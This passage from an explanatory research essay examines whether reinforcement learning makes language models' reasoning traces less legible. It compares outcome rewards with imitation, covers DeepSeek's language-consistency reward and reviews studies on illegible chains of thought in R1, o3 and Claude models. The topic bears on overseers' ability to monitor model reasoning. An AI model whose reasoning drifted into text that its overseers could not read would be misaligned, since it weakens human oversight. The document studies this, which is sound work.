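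A penalty of fixed strength β reduces the reward that the best policy earns, but only slightly. If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability 0.001 and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the best penalised policy is right 95.7% of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.05. Its correct solutions keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, so their language is unchanged. A real network may be unable to represent this policy, or training may fail to find it.

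### Thirty small training runs

Sullivan and Koller compared outcome rewards with imitation. They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, with five random seeds for each combination of model and method. None of the models had prior instruction training. For the outcome rewards they used *DAPO*'s recipe, which drops the KL penalty, and for imitation they used the written solutions that come with the problems.

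They tested legibility by cutting each trace after every tenth of its length. Three other small instruction-tuned models read each partial trace without seeing the question and guessed the writer's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A trace counts as legible if these readers can guess the answer early on.

The last two columns below give the area between the two methods' legibility curves. A negative number means readers followed the imitation-trained model's output better.

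| Model | Correct before training | After outcome rewards | After imitation | Legibility difference | With accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The untrained models often answered the question, then invented and answered new ones. The first column counts a response as correct if either its first or its last answer was right. Training scored only the last answer, so Qwen could gain a lot just by learning to stop after answering the question. Sullivan and Koller estimate that learning to stop accounts for about two thirds of Qwen's improvement. Llama and Gemma had to learn more that was new to them, and they were the only models whose traces became less legible than after imitation.

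The researchers conclude that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. This is plausible, since a model that already solves a problem in plain language can do so more often. But Qwen is the only model that didn't need new behaviour, and it also differs from the other two in size and training data. Training one model on both an easy and a hard task would be a better test. The difference between Llama and Gemma doesn't clearly fit the hypothesis, because the task was newest to Gemma but Llama drifted more. Sullivan and Koller explain that Gemma succeeded too rarely for the reward to change it much.

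The comparison also has no fixed baseline, because both methods change the model. A negative number could mean that outcome rewards made the traces less legible, that imitating clear human solutions made them more legible, or both. The readers may have seen many GSM8K-style solutions during their own training, which would make the imitation-trained models easier for them to follow.

Guessing an answer from part of a trace also doesn't correspond closely to how people read. On a problem about how many DVDs a shopkeeper sold, the Llama model trained on outcomes writes in complete sentences, but it starts by listing the numbers of customers and reaches the sums later than the imitation-trained model does. The whole trace is easy to follow, but a reader who sees only the first half has less information from which to guess the answer.

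The same trace does change the meaning in one place, where it gives "the total number of customers who bought 2 DVDs" as four, when two customers bought four DVDs between them. In another problem, a man pays to have his dog groomed, and the model calls the price the cost of the dog. A person can work out what was meant in both cases, and the researchers acknowledge that none of their models became as unreadable as GPT-5 in the extract.

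To find out whether the runs drifted in the same direction, Sullivan and Koller replaced the readers with the same model trained by the same method from other seeds. For Llama (−0.17) and Gemma (−0.09), runs trained on outcomes understood one another less well than imitation-trained runs did, which suggests that each run had developed its own habits. For Qwen, the runs trained on outcomes understood one another better (+0.56). These figures are harder to interpret because the readers change along with the writers. The outcome-trained Qwen models were better at arithmetic, which may have made them better readers, though the difference was still +0.39 when the researchers matched the writers' accuracy.

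The experiment doesn't measure how much keeping language ordinary reduces reward, because every run used either outcome rewards with no protection for ordinary language or imitation alone. Sullivan and Koller plan to test their theorem about caps later. A direct test would train the same model with several strengths of protection and measure how much each one reduces accuracy.

### A reward for staying in one language

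DeepSeek came closer to such a test when it trained R1. To keep R1 from mixing languages as R1-Zero had, the company added a language-consistency reward:

words in the target language / all words in the trace

*DeepSeek-R1* adds the share of words in the target language directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1, a percentage point of target-language words is worth as much as a percentage point of accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and never mixes languages scores 1.80 on average, while one that is right 85% of the time but writes a tenth of its words in another language scores 1.75. The designers were therefore willing to give up some accuracy to keep the language consistent.

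DeepSeek tested a reward for staying in the target language on a seven-billion-parameter model that mixed languages during training. The share of words in the target language fell steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on mathematics was about the same with the reward, and performance on programming was slightly worse. These results come from one fairly small model.

GRPO may help explain why the loss in reward is small. In training R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the language reward can determine the update without competing with correctness. If only some are right, a correct answer in mixed language still earns at least as much as a wrong one in a single language, because the language reward can't exceed 1.

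Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's result as consistent with their theorem about caps, but almost any small loss from adding another goal to the reward would also be consistent with it. The share of words in one language also differs from their measure of drift. They note that bilingual people mix languages too, so a mixed trace can be perfectly natural. A trace that only repeated the word "camping" would get the maximum score for language consistency.

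R1-Zero mixed languages despite a KL penalty, but the penalty was very weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a divergence of 100 produced a penalty of only 0.1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, over a run of 10,400 steps, so the penalty never held the model close to its starting point. R1-Zero therefore provides little evidence about how much a stronger penalty with a fixed reference model would have reduced the reward.

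How much accuracy a model loses by working in a particular language depends on how well it already knows that language. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason in the language of the question. Without its language-consistency reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English. Its English was presumably no less natural than its other languages. The reward lowered accuracy because it made the model work in languages it knew less well. Adding a reward based on the model's own English responses improved its combined score for accuracy and consistency, so better training can recover part of the loss.

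### Accuracy and legibility in larger models

Larger models sometimes reason in much stranger language, but there is usually no comparison run to show how much reward they would lose by keeping it plain. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models. The reasoning models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then returned to coherent language in the final response. Claude models were more legible. Among models with the same kind of training, larger ones tended to write less legible traces, and harder questions led to more illegible text.

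Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped. Cutting off the reasoning once its legibility fell below a threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the models were using the text after the cut. But the cut also shortens the reasoning, and removing the same amount of plain text would probably reduce accuracy too. Rewriting only the illegible passages in plain language would test the effect of the wording more directly, although the rewriter would have to understand them first.

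In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful one model's reasoning is to another. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Two weaker models received increasingly long portions of each trace and tried to finish the problem. A trace's transfer utility is the weaker models' average accuracy over all the portions. Unlike Sullivan and Koller's readers, these models had to reach the correct answer.

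The more accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. Brevity doesn't explain this, since the correlation was still −0.37 after allowing for length. Roytburg and colleagues report a narrow range of uncertainty for the first figure (−0.42 to −0.36), but that range can't reflect how much the result depends on which 12 models they chose. The correlation calculated from the models' published ranks alone is about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

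| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and also wrote the most useful traces. A person might find its long, repetitive traces tiring, but Roytburg and colleagues used no human readers. R1 ranked third on this measure, although Jose often found its traces illegible, so a model's standing depends heavily on how its traces are judged. A weaker model can apparently use a trace as a whole even when some passages are nonsense.

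Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the trade-off is inevitable or exists because nobody has trained models to avoid it. They tested three learned reward models, one of which scores individual steps, and found that among correct solutions the scores had almost no relation to transfer utility. Training on those scores would therefore have done little to encourage useful traces. Comparing finished models can't show whether the trade-off is inevitable, because the models differ in much more than how clearly they write.

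The newest models raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model the company had trained, but its reasoning as somewhat denser, harder to interpret and more full of jargon than that of earlier models. Belshaw (2026) summarizes Anthropic's observations that, in long reinforcement-learning attempts, the model sometimes used invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis but went back to normal language when responding to people. Sherwood News quotes one passage, apparently about a card game, that strings together capital letters, skulls and playing cards with hyphens.

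If a model becomes more capable and harder to read at the same time, neither change necessarily caused the other. The long attempts could have improved its problem-solving while the reward didn't depend on its style. To measure how much reward is lost by keeping the reasoning plain, Anthropic would have to train a similar model with a reward for plain reasoning and compare the two.

### Why traces become unreadable

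The price of ordinary language depends on what the odd language does for the model.

| Explanation | What happens if the designer requires plain language |
|---|---|
| Odd wording helps the model reason or saves tokens | Accuracy falls or the working gets longer |
| Wording drifts because the reward ignores it | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Training has reinforced a useless habit | Accuracy stays the same or improves |

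Belshaw favours the first explanation for Claude, and compares its jargon to compression rather than a private language. People also abbreviate when they take notes for themselves. Designers often encourage brevity by reducing the reward for long traces, so a model might learn to drop words it doesn't need.

Some abbreviations don't save any tokens. DeepSeek's V3.2, which was trained with both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward, writes increasingly clipped sentences as a trace goes on. In one puzzle about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage in this shorthand took 92 tokens, and writing the words out in full reduced it to 89. If the model had learned its abbreviations from the length penalty, it should have found ones that used fewer tokens. It more likely picked up the style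 of human notes, where abbreviations save effort.

The occasional Chinese words in such traces sometimes have a similar origin. One trace contains 也不知到, a misspelling of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound alike, so a person typing Chinese by sound can easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably copied the mistake from human text. A trace can therefore be hard to read because the model is imitating people who were writing quickly for themselves.

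This evidence comes from a few examples in one model and doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim" and used ordinary words in unfamiliar ways too often for selective quotation to account for it. Repeating a word is an unlikely way to save tokens. People who compared o3's traces from before and after its safety training found that much of the extreme repetition appeared afterwards, while some words had already taken on new meanings during reinforcement learning. The repetition and the new meanings may therefore have different causes.

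Reinforcement learning can easily produce useless habits. If a strange word happens to appear in several early successes, training reinforces it even if it didn't help. On hard problems, the model may have too few successes for this effect to average out. Once the word is common, it appears in most successes and most failures, so the reward doesn't push the model to drop it.

That would also explain why Sullivan and Koller's runs developed different habits from different seeds. If odd wording were the most efficient way to solve arithmetic problems, the runs should have moved towards similar wording, unless many codes worked equally well. Jose's result suggests that the odd wording is useful, because cutting the trace shouldn't do so much harm if the wording is a useless habit. But the same part of a trace can contain both readable working and odd words, so the odd words may still contribute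 nothing.

Other capable models produce readable traces, which suggests that good reasoning doesn't require odd language. However, their developers may have trained them on readable examples or rewarded clear traces, and usually don't publish enough detail to tell. If the developers did take such steps, the readable traces are evidence that these steps don't reduce performance too much, but they don't show that the language would have stayed plain without them. Readers also disagree about how common odd language is. Some who have worked with R1 find its traces usually easy to follow.

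Designers can give up less reward by requiring ordinary language in only part of the text. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be more helpful, it applied the reward for human preferences only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A story generator could likewise plan the wedding of Anna and Tom in clipped notes and write only the finished story in good prose. Habits learned in the notes may still carry over to the story, because the same network writes both. Claudish, which users complain about in the text they receive, may have started this way.
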